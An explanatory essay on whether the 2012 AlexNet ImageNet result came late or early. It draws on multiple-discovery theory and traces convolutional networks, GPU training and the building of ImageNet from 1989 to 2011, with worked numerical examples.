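# Was the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough overdue or premature?

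## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AlexNet is a computer program that recognizes objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. In the autumn of 2012, it won by about ten percentage points in the ImageNet contest, a yearly competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet was a neural network, a kind of program that most computer vision researchers had stopped taking seriously. Dotan and Milli (2020) report in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that by 2014 nearly every entry was a neural network.

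People disagree about whether the 2012 result came late or early. It looks late because the graphics cards and labeled photographs it relied on had existed for some years, and similar networks had already won smaller contests. But AlexNet's lead was far larger than earlier rounds of the contest gave reason to expect, which makes the result seem early. People also disagree about how soon another team would have done the same thing. The answer matters for judging how much individual choices, such as a graduate student's choice of project, can change the date or order of technical advances.

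### Neural networks, filters and errors

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a connection strength (a weight), adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. In a network for images, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels. The last layer has one unit for each category, and that unit's output is the category's score. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them using labeled data, which consists of examples paired with the right answer, such as a photograph and the name of the object in it.

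Backpropagation computes the adjustments. For each training photograph, the program compares the network's scores with the right answer. It then works from the last layer back to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with other photographs. Most of this work is multiplication and addition that a machine can do in parallel. Graphics cards (GPUs), which were built to draw three-dimensional scenes for video games, suit this kind of arithmetic, as Hsu (2025) points out in the Computer History Museum's history *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*.

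A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position in an image. Take an image six pixels wide and six pixels high. Its three left-hand columns are dark (value 0) and its three right-hand columns are bright (value 1). The filter is three pixels wide and three high, with −1 in every cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. To apply it, lay it over a patch of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it and add up the nine products. Sliding the filter one column at a time gives four results:

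| Image columns under the filter | Pixels in each row | Sum over three rows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 × (0 − 0) | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 × (1 − 0) | 3 |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 × (1 − 0) | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 × (1 − 1) | 0 |

The output is high only where dark meets bright, so this filter detects that kind of vertical edge anywhere in the image. It needs nine weights, which it uses at each of the 16 positions where it fits on this image. A layer with a separate unit for each position, each connected to all 36 pixels, would need 576 weights. In a working network, training also sets the filters' weights. Each layer has many filters, and later layers apply theirs to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to textures and parts of objects.

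Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which is different from a chip's speed. A card that runs at a tenth of the speed can reach the same total in ten times as many days, provided the network fits in its memory. Whether somebody could have trained AlexNet in an earlier year therefore depends partly on how much money and time they were willing to spend.

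Top-5 error, the contest's main score, is the share of images whose correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. If the system guesses jaguar, cheetah, leopard, lynx and tabby cat for a photograph of a leopard, its answer counts as correct. Five random guesses among 1,000 categories would give an error of 99.5%.

### Overdue, premature and overdetermined

A result is overdue if all its ingredients were available and affordable for years before anyone combined them. It is premature if it came earlier than one would expect from the trends in its field and its inputs. It is overdetermined if it would have come at about the same time by another route if the actual one had failed. The counterfactual delay is how much later the result would have come without a given person, team or event.

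An overdue invention can have a short or a long counterfactual delay. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose technical and scientific predecessors were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Despite that long wait, the maser seems to have been overdetermined by the time it came. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow arrived at it independently at about the same time as Townes, and the three men shared a Nobel Prize.

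A result can be both overdue and premature, because the two words compare its date with different things. According to Hsu, CUDA, which made Nvidia's graphics cards easier to program for general use, dates from 2007, and the ImageNet collection was completed in 2009. If a 2009 graphics card was good enough and cheap enough, and the training methods were known, AlexNet was three years overdue relative to affordable hardware.

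Another way to judge the timing is by the trend in error rates. According to Dotan and Milli, the best error rate before neural networks entered the contest was 25.8%, and AlexNet's was 16.4%. If other methods had kept improving by two percentage points a year from 2011, they would have reached AlexNet's level around 2016, which would make the result about four years early. The two-point rate is an assumption made for illustration, and a trend drawn from only two earlier contests is weak evidence. Hsu calls the progress in those contests marginal.

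The breakthrough also looks premature by a third standard, the field's beliefs at the time, because few vision researchers expected a neural network to win. But beliefs can lag behind the evidence, so a result that surprised the experts may still have been overdue given the available hardware.

Estimating a counterfactual delay takes more imagination, as an example from biology shows. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two coworkers published evidence that genes are made of DNA. In *A Speculative History of DNA*, Cobb (2016) imagines that Avery had died during surgery ten years earlier and considers who might have taken his place. Two other scientists had worked on the same bacterial phenomenon, but neither had tried to identify the substance behind it, and both died in the Second World War. Avery's brother Roy, a microbiologist, or his colleague Alphonse Dochez might have carried on the work at a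 similar pace. Scientists might also have made the discovery by studying the structure of DNA or how cells make proteins. Cobb concludes that somebody would inevitably have made it, though probably by a slower and more complicated path.

Textbooks often credit a 1952 experiment on viruses by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase, but the eight years between Avery's paper and that experiment are a poor estimate of the counterfactual delay. Hershey had followed Avery's work closely, and his data were contaminated. Cobb argues that without Avery's finding the experiment might have come later and would have needed cleaner results to convince anyone. Dating AlexNet's replacement by the networks of 2013 would be the same mistake, since by then every team could have read the Toronto paper.

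### Three events under one name

The word "breakthrough" covers three different things that happened around 2012. A network reached a certain accuracy on ImageNet, computer vision researchers came to believe that neural networks were the best way forward, and money and talent began to pour into neural networks, in vision and far beyond it.

Accuracy alone did not change researchers' minds. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had won four image contests with neural networks in about the sixteen months before the Toronto win, and most of the field carried on as before. Hsu attributes this to the smaller datasets used in those contests. Dotan and Milli agree that size mattered, but they add that no contest can justify such a shift alone, because researchers first have to accept that success on the test promises success elsewhere. Researchers made that assumption about ImageNet but not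 about the earlier contests. In 2010 and 2011 ImageNet was still a side event to an older, better-established image contest. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, though both were fitted after the fact to a single case. If they are right, the timing of the shift depended on when a test existed that skeptics would accept, as well as on when a network could pass it.

The boom in money and talent had its own causes. Dotan and Milli cite figures from OpenAI, the AI company that Sutskever later helped to found, showing that the training compute behind leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every three and a half months in the years that followed. They also quote Matthew Zeiler, a winner of the 2013 contest, who thought the speech-recognition results shortly before ImageNet were very promising but recalled that they never took off with the public in the same way.

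Each of these events could have its own counterfactual delay. If Toronto had not entered in 2012, and three other teams had each cut the error by three or four points over the next two years, the same accuracy would have arrived slightly late. But no single result would have been as shocking as a ten-point lead, and the field might have taken much longer to be convinced. Even if computer vision researchers had stayed unconvinced, companies might still have invested heavily because of speech recognition.

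Scientists can take years to accept a finding, as they did with DNA. According to Cobb, there was no single moment at which scientists realized what genes are made of. Avery published his finding in 1944, and the idea that genes are made of DNA became a common working hypothesis in the 1950s. As late as 1961, an article in *Nature* still left open the possibility that genes were proteins.

### Multiple discovery

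Sociologists have long studied whether discoveries depend on particular people, mainly by collecting cases in which several people made the same discovery independently. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes Potter on the best-known example, Alexander Graham Bell filing his telephone patent a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray in 1876. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that more than one person had made independently. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarizes their paper as arguing that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on a single inventor. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their remark that at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad. Given railroads and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

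The sociologist Robert Merton took the idea further in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. In a 1961 paper, he had claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton's explanation was that the first person to publish forestalls the others. Merton's evidence included scientists' anxiety about priority, since nobody would worry about being first unless rivals were close behind.

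The argument from simultaneous discovery to inevitability is that if several people reach a result at about the same time without knowing of one another, removing any one of them would hardly change the date, because the others would still reach it.

Having more teams work on a problem makes a result more likely only if their chances of success are at least partly independent. If five teams each have a 20% chance of reaching a result within a year, and their chances are independent, then the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five depend on the same thing, such as one dataset or piece of code that may or may not appear, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 20%. A historian who only counted the teams would see strong redundancy in both cases, although the second has none.

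In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu tested Merton's claim on a large scale. If many people search independently, each with a small chance of success, the number of discoverers per discovery should follow a Poisson distribution, in which cases with very many discoverers are extremely rare. Li and colleagues found far more such cases than this model predicts. The pattern held in Merton's 264 cases, a later collection of 1,434, a database of protein structures and their own set drawn from millions of journal articles. They conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent of one another, but they still think the results support Merton's main claim.

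That conclusion leans on a generous idea of what counts as the same discovery. Their measure, the disruption index, is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high value means that later authors cite the new paper in place of the older work. When two high-scoring papers displace the same older paper, Li and colleagues count them as a multiple. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church qualify because both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s, although they did so with quite different mathematics. Another of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling on the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick had seen data from Franklin's laboratory before they built their model, so this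 pair was hardly independent.

The most serious objection is that no list can include the discoveries that nobody made. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, reports critics' related complaint that the theory does not account for discoveries made only once. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of famous cases show only that multiple discovery is possible, and looks for studies that measure how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through, the risk of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017, a field with unusually complete records, found that more than one team had independently worked out 2.9% of them.

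Clancy uses such figures to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an abandoned idea. If the chance of rediscovery is 2% to 3% a year and stays constant, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, it drops to 12%. The same model also gives a counterfactual delay, which is the average wait, or one divided by the yearly chance: 40 years at 2.5%, ten years at 10% and two years at 50%. A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption for a field like machine learning, where computing keeps getting cheaper, and Clancy admits that the chance could rise or fall.

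Clancy thinks the higher figures apply to ideas that people can recognize as important in advance, because more researchers pursue them. In the protein records, the most popular cluster of structures drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Discoveries are fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards. Soviet and American mathematics, which developed in partial isolation during the Cold War, give some idea of how long such discoveries can be delayed. Clancy cites a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and then learned that Soviet colleagues had already done a lot of work on such problems.

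The ImageNet result is hard to place on this scale. Many teams in computer vision were trying to lower the error rate, but very few were trying to do it with a neural network. Dotan and Milli count no neural networks among the contest's entries in 2010 and 2011, and one in 2012. So Merton's condition about attention clearly held for the goal of lowering the error rate, but much less clearly for the use of neural networks to do it.

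### Stent's premature discoveries

"Premature" also has a meaning in the history of science that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed in 1972. A&O's *Prematurity and Uniqueness*, a teaching page, quotes his criterion that a discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example was Avery's finding that genes are made of DNA, which Stent argued Avery's colleagues had no way to fit into what they knew.

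The example drew objections. Wyatt (1975), in *Knowledge and Prematurity*, gave a different account, in which part of the difficulty was technical. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg submitted a reply to *Scientific American*, which did not publish it. Its title in the archive, *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity'*, shows that he disputed the label. Cobb, too, writes that scores of researchers soon accepted what Avery's work implied, though others stayed skeptical.

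In Stent's sense, a finding is premature if its field cannot make sense of it. A finding can be years ahead of a trend and still make sense to the field. AlexNet scored lower on an error measure that vision researchers already used, on photographs they already had, and the leading papers in the field soon adopted its approach. It was therefore not premature in Stent's sense, even if it was ahead of the error trend. In the sections that follow, "premature" means ahead of a trend.

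### Observations that would favor each reading

| Reading | Observations that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Overdue | A graphics card from several years before 2012, at a price a university laboratory could pay, could train a network to the same accuracy in a reasonable time, using training methods and labeled photographs available then. |
| Premature | Other methods would have needed years to reach AlexNet's error rate, or AlexNet used far more training compute than was usual for its date. |
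| Overdetermined | Teams that knew nothing of the Toronto work were already training large networks on similar data in 2012, or had firm plans to do so. |
| Dependent on one team | Groups with the same hardware and data were working on other methods, and the comparable results that followed drew on Toronto's paper, code or former students. |

Other teams matched AlexNet quickly. If many groups could do so within a year, the skills and equipment must have been widespread, which supports the view that the result was overdue. But their speed is much weaker evidence about whether any of them would have tried without having seen the network win.

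## From LeNet to networks trained on graphics cards, 1989–2010

Convolutional networks were in commercial use more than a decade before AlexNet. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train one that read handwritten zip codes from the US mail. They kept enlarging the design, called LeNet, for most of the next decade. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, the version that banks used to read checks.

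### LeNet and its training times

LeNet-5 passes a 32 × 32 pixel image through seven layers. The first layer applies six filters of 5 × 5 weights, producing six grids of 28 × 28 outputs. The second averages blocks of four neighboring outputs, shrinking each grid to 14 × 14 and making the exact position of a pen stroke matter less. Another layer of filters and another round of averaging leave sixteen grids of 5 × 5. The last three layers have 120, 84 and 10 units, and each of the final 10 represents one digit. The network has about 345,000 connections, but many share a weight, so training sets only 60,000 weights. LeNet-1, an early version, had about 2,600 weights.

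To compare methods, LeCun and colleagues built MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Half of the test digits came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students. LeNet-1 misread 1.7% of the test digits and LeNet-5 misread 0.95%. Adding 540,000 slightly distorted copies of the training digits cut LeNet-5's error to 0.8%. Training took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor of a Silicon Graphics server. The 1998 article gives the check reader's volume as several million checks a day in the abstract but millions a month in the introduction, so it is unclear how widely banks used it.

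Computing power and data limited the size of these networks. LeCun and colleagues wrote that they did not consider a network as complex as LeNet-5 in 1989 because training it would have taken several weeks and required more data than they had.

Training time was still a problem in 1993, when the laboratory had designed a larger LeNet and had to decide whether to spend three weeks training it on 60,000 digits. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, worked out how to predict the result from shorter runs. Their method uses the error on the training examples as well as the error on new ones. With few examples, a network fits its training data closely and does badly on new data. As the training set grows, the two errors approach a common value, *a*. For a training set of *n* examples, the simplest form of their model is

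test error = *a* + *b*/*n*^α

training error = *a* − *b*/*n*^α

where *b* and α are constants for a given network and task. The sum of the two errors is always 2*a*, and the difference between them shrinks as *n* grows.

Suppose a network has a test error of 5% and a training error of 1% when trained on 2,500 digits, and 4% and 2% when trained on 10,000. The two errors add up to 6% both times, so *a* is half of that, 3%. The difference between them halved from 4% to 2% when the number of digits quadrupled. With 40,000 digits it should halve again to 1%, which puts the test error at 3.5%. More data could never bring this network's test error below 3%, so getting below that would require a different design.

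After training the larger LeNet on 12,000 digits, Cortes and colleagues predicted that with all 60,000 it would make fewer than half as many errors as the old LeNet. When they ran the full training, the measured error agreed well with the prediction. So in 1993 the laboratory had evidence that a bigger network with more data would do better, and a way to estimate by how much. But each run took three weeks, so one machine could test only about seventeen designs a year.

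### Why most researchers preferred support vector machines

LeNet's main rival, the support vector machine, came partly from the same laboratory. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, who had worked on the learning curves, helped develop it. In its basic form, the method separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. This search has a single best answer, whereas training a neural network could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. LeCun and colleagues found that this did not seem to be a major problem in practice, but they called the reason "somewhat of a theoretical mystery."

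Support vector machines were also about as accurate as LeNet-5 on MNIST. One had an error rate of 1.1%, and a modified version matched LeNet-5's 0.8%. LeCun and colleagues thought this remarkable because the method used no knowledge about images and would have done just as well with the pixels in scrambled order. But a standard support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications to read one digit, while LeNet-5 needed roughly 400,000. Another variant needed at most twice as many multiplications as LeNet-5, but its error rate was 1.1%.

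Networks with many layers were hard to train because backpropagation multiplies the error signal by some factor at each layer. If the factor is 0.25, only about a thousandth of the signal is left after five layers, and the weights in the early layers hardly change. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) recall in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that the deep networks people had trained successfully either had few weights, as LeNet did, or relied on pretraining, which sets the starting weights layer by layer on unlabeled data. They also describe a trend on MNIST toward more complex support vector machines and combinations of these with neural networks.

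A support vector machine was a reasonable choice for most researchers because it had a clearer theory than a neural network and gave similar accuracy on the data they had. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as databases grew.

### Convolution as one matrix multiplication

A simple program for a convolutional network slides each filter across the image and computes one output at a time. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla, Puri and Simard replaced these separate computations with one large matrix multiplication per layer.

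A 2 × 2 filter fits in four positions on a 3 × 3 image, such as one with the rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 0). The four pixels under the filter at each position become one row of a table, read from left to right and top to bottom. Each filter's weights are listed in the same order. Filter A, with (1, 0) above (0, 1), becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). Filter B, with (0, 1) above (1, 0), becomes (0, 1, 1, 0).

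| Position | Pixels | Output of filter A (1, 0, 0, 1) | Output of filter B (0, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2, 0, 1, 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 1, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 4 |

For filter A at the top right, for example, the sum is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 + 3×1 = 5. The pixels now form a matrix of four rows and four columns, and the filters form a second matrix with one column per filter. Multiplying the two gives all eight outputs at once.

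Backpropagation can use the same table. Suppose raising each of filter A's four outputs by one unit would change the error by 1, 0, −1 and 0 respectively. The filter's first weight multiplied the pixels in the first column of the table, which are 1, 2, 0 and 1. The effect of that weight on the error is therefore 1×1 + 2×0 + 0×(−1) + 1×0 = 1. Doing this for every weight of every filter is another matrix multiplication.

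The rewriting saves no arithmetic, and it uses more memory because the table repeats pixels. The center pixel of the small image appears four times. In LeNet-5's first layer, the table has 784 rows of 25 numbers, about nineteen times as many numbers as the image has pixels. The rewritten version is faster because of the way a computer fetches data. Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig (2010), in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that ordinary convolution is hard to speed up because it jumps around in memory and uses some values more often than others. In the table, the numbers lie in the order the program needs them, and programmers had already written very fast code for multiplying matrices.

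A graphics card suits this work because every output is computed the same way and independently of the others. Strigl and colleagues used a GeForce GTX 275 with 30 processors, each of which has eight arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. At its peak, the card could do about 1,011 billion operations a second, compared with about 90 billion for the Intel processor in the same computer. The card also exchanged data with its own memory six times as fast. Small networks gain less because they have too few outputs to use all the units. Moving data between the card and the rest of the computer is slow, so programs keep the weights on the card throughout training.

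### Six years of networks on graphics cards

Microsoft researchers Steinkraus, Buck and Simard proposed using graphics cards to train machine-learning models almost nine years before the ImageNet result. Their patent application, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, claims a priority date of December 9, 2003. They wanted faster training because a handwriting recognizer for one language could take three weeks or more to train. Bell Labs had earlier put LeNet's predecessors on special-purpose chips, but LeCun and colleagues admitted that ordinary computers quickly made those chips obsolete. Graphics cards avoided this problem because the video game market funded a faster generation every year or two.

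Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a network with two layers of weights on MNIST, using consumer graphics cards of a kind that sold for $200 to $500. The cards could only draw, so the program had to express its arithmetic as drawing operations. It stored weights and pixels as images, then had the card draw a triangle whose "colors" were the results of the calculation. The card had to compute each pixel separately, so even adding up a row of products took several rounds of drawing. Training needed about twenty small drawing programs.

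With 1,000 units in the middle layer, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times as fast as a plain program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. With 200 units it was only 1.3 times as fast. An ATI card was seven times as fast but rounded its numbers more coarsely. Training adds up very small changes, and many of them were lost in the rounding, so the error rate was about twice as high.

Chellapilla and colleagues moved to convolutional networks a year later and still programmed the graphics card through drawing commands. According to a summary by OpenGenus, they tested on the MNIST digits and a set of Latin characters in 94 classes. The matrix method made the network 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on an ordinary processor and 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast on a graphics card.

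From 2007, CUDA let programmers program graphics cards in a language close to C instead of through drawing commands. Support vector machines were among the first methods to benefit. In *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, Catanzaro and colleagues (2008) trained them 9 to 35 times as fast as a widely used program did on an ordinary processor.

At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, used a GeForce GTX 280 graphics card to train deep belief networks. These networks learn regularities in unlabeled data one layer at a time, and researchers often used them for pretraining. A four-layer network with 100 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, took about a day to train instead of several weeks. For large networks, they measured speed-ups of up to 70 times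 over a dual-core processor. But the networks learned without labels, so the result gave no direct evidence that a large network trained on labeled photographs would beat other methods.

Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* lists a 2009 paper by Rafael Uetz and Sven Behnke, whose group in Bonn was working on object recognition, that used CUDA for this work. In December of that year, Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, trained a convolutional network on a GeForce GTX 285, using 24,300 stereo pairs of photographs of small toys from the NORB collection. The network's error on new photographs was 8.6%. The card was 95 to 115 times as fast as one core of an Intel processor. They wrote that they next wanted to train such networks on large sets of high-resolution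 natural photographs, and they included a picture of two desktop computers with eight graphics processors each.

Strigl and colleagues in Innsbruck used the cheapest setup for which a price is known, a whole computer that cost about €900 in the fall of 2009. Two of the three were students. The team wrote a library that could train convolutional networks of any layout and made the code public. On LeNet-5 and a similar network, the graphics card was 2 to 24 times as fast as the processor, with greater speedups on larger networks. They timed runs of 1,000 training steps and did not try to set an accuracy record.

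Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group, which later built the contest-winning DanNet, set a record on MNIST. They asked why nobody had simply trained a very large ordinary network on it. Their best network used no convolutional filters or pretraining. It had five layers of 500 to 2,500 units each, followed by ten output units, and 12 million weights in all. Before each pass through the data, the program rotated, stretched and bent every training digit in a new way, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

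This network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35%. The best earlier results, 0.39% and 0.40%, came from more complex methods. Training took 114.5 hours on a GeForce GTX 280, which ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Without the card, it would have taken about half a year. Many layers and plain backpropagation were therefore enough, at least for digits, given enough computing power. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

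### Why the field did not change

One possible reason is that the speed-ups were too small to matter. The published figures are hard to compare because each team measured its graphics card against a different program.

| Work | Speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | 3.3 | A plain program on one processor |
| The same | About 1.5 | The same processor with Intel's math library |
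| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | 3.1 to 4.1 | A processor without the matrix method |
| The same | About 1.3 | A processor with the matrix method |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Up to 70 | A dual-core processor |
| Scherer and Behnke, 2009 | 95 to 115 | One core, with no tuning beyond the compiler's |
| Strigl and colleagues, 2010 | 2 to 24 | An Intel Core i7 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | 40 | A standard processor |

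The figures of 1.5 and 1.3 are the card's speed-up divided by the speed-up from better software on the ordinary processor, so in 2005 and 2006 a researcher could get most of the benefit without a graphics card.

By 2009 this was no longer true. The factor of about 100 in Bonn overstates the card's advantage, since a well-written program using all four cores of the processor would have been much faster than the single-core version. The peak speeds of the Innsbruck computer suggest that a fair figure would be closer to ten, but that would still cut a ten-week run to one week. Small speed-ups therefore explain the slow start, but not why so little changed in 2009 and 2010.

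Another possible reason is that the programs were too rigid. Raschka says this of the early convolutional networks on graphics cards, whose layouts were largely fixed in the code. There is good evidence that the first ones were rigid. Strigl and colleagues describe the 2006 program as limited to one particular network and tied to an outdated way of programming. Scherer and Behnke chose filters of 8 × 8 weights partly because 64 weights suited the card, and they merged filtering and shrinking into one step to save memory. They also had to process images in batches, although others working on digits preferred to update the weights after every image.

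The Innsbruck library weakens this explanation. Raschka counts it among the rigid programs, but it handled networks of any layout, and anyone could download it. Before 2010, rigid code probably slowed researchers who wanted to try many designs, but after that a determined student could work around it.

The lack of large labeled datasets fits the evidence better. Four of the six projects in the table used handwritten digits or networks designed for them. LeNet-5 had already brought the error on MNIST below 1%, so no later method could win by ten percentage points there, as AlexNet did on ImageNet. The 2010 record beat the previous best by four images in 10,000, or 0.04 percentage points. LeCun and colleagues had put the uncertainty in MNIST error rates at about 0.1 percentage points. The 2010 network still misclassified 35 images. Many of these were digits that people would also find ambiguous,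 and the network's second guess was right for 30 of the 35.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) combined several networks and lowered the error again, to 0.31%. They noted that no one else had made a substantial improvement in seven years. A skeptic could accept all these results and still doubt that neural networks would work on photographs.

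Each team also found its own way around the shortage of labels. Cireşan and colleagues made more training examples by distorting the digits they had, which works because a slightly distorted 7 is still a 7. Distorting photographs of a few dogs would not show a network what other breeds look like. Raina and colleagues trained without labels. Scherer and Behnke used images of real objects, but their training set had only 24,300 of them, less than half as many as MNIST. It is hard to show what a large network can do with a training set that small.

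Few vision researchers may have noticed these papers. According to Raschka's references, the 2006 paper appeared at a workshop on handwriting recognition, Uetz and Behnke's at a conference on intelligent computing, and the Innsbruck paper at a conference on parallel processing. Scherer and Behnke presented at a workshop on large-scale machine learning. These venues suited papers about speed, but a vision researcher who read only the field's main journals and conferences could easily have missed all four.

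### How long the tool went unused

The idea of training neural networks on graphics cards preceded AlexNet by almost nine years, counting from the patent's priority date, or about seven, counting from the 2005 paper. Both figures overstate how long useful hardware went unused, because the cards of 2005 were barely better than a well-programmed processor. In 2009, several teams had large speed-ups on cards that a student could buy, so the delay that needs explaining is the roughly three years between then and AlexNet.

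One of the largest networks Scherer and Behnke timed took 34.1 milliseconds per image to train on a graphics card. At that speed, one pass through 1.2 million photographs, the size of the later ImageNet training set, would take about eleven hours, compared with 52 days on one processor core. Twenty passes, as many as LeNet-5 made through its digits, would take nine and a half days on the card. Almost any university group could have managed this. But the network had far fewer filters than AlexNet, and nobody knows how well it would have classified the photographs, so the timings show only that hardware did not rule out a serious attempt in 2009.

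By 2010, groups at Microsoft, Stanford, Bonn, Innsbruck and Schmidhuber's institute had all trained networks on graphics cards. If any one of them had not existed, the technique would have arrived hardly any later. But the groups were not fully independent. Strigl and colleagues took the matrix method from Chellapilla and colleagues, and Cireşan and colleagues cited both Microsoft papers. Four of the five groups published within about a year of one another, and all four used CUDA, so a delay at Nvidia would probably have held up all four.

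## How a million labeled images became available, 2007–2011

A team at Princeton presented ImageNet, a public collection of 3.2 million labeled photographs, six months before Scherer and Behnke presented their network for photographs of toys. ImageNet later grew to more than 14 million, and AlexNet was trained on photographs from it.

### The collections before ImageNet

In the 2000s, vision researchers mostly compared their methods on small image collections. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) and *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describe most of the collections in the table.

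| Collection | Images | Categories | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | About 9,000 | 101 | Usually 15 to 30 training images per category |
| PASCAL VOC, 2010 | 19,737 | 20 | Few categories |
| LabelMe | About 30,000 | About 200 | Labelers chose their own names for objects |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | Images of 32 × 32 pixels |
| Tiny Images | 80 million | Tens of thousands | 32 × 32 pixels, and most labels wrong |
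| ImageNet, 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 | Covered only 12 branches of its planned hierarchy |

A network with millions of weights would overfit most of these collections, memorizing the training images and doing badly on new ones. If most of the 30 training photographs of leopards show the same dry grass, the network can label them correctly based on the grass.

Comparing the number of weights with the information in the labels gives a rough measure of the risk of overfitting. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely categories takes about 10 bits (yes-or-no answers), and picking one of 101 takes 6.7. With 30 training images per category, Caltech-101's labels hold about 20,000 bits, while those of the first ImageNet contest hold about 12.6 million. AlexNet had 60 million weights, which is about 3,000 weights per bit on Caltech-101 and five per bit on the contest data.

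This ratio is only a guide. The network that set the digit-recognition record in 2010 had about 60 weights per bit and still did well, because Cireşan and colleagues kept distorting the training digits. A network can overfit even at five weights per bit, so ImageNet reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Tiny Images was easily large enough, but its makers had taken the results of web searches without checking them. Deng and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 25% of the images matched their labels. To test how much this mattered, they had a program classify photographs of 16 kinds of mammals by a vote among the labels of the 100 most similar images in a collection. The program did better with checked images than with unchecked ones, and a different method that used full-size photographs did better still. Neither method was a neural network, so the test shows only that clean labels and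 larger images helped the methods of the time.

### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li had built the Caltech-101 image dataset as a doctoral student, checking the images herself over a few months. In January 2007, she became a professor at Princeton and decided to build a much larger one. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on her memoir, she was struck by an estimate that the average person recognizes about 30,000 kinds of objects. She wanted the new dataset to cover all of them.

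The categories came from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into about 80,000 groups of synonyms arranged in a hierarchy. A husky, for example, is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a carnivore. Li dropped intangible nouns such as "truth" and kept about 22,000 categories of things that people can count and photograph.

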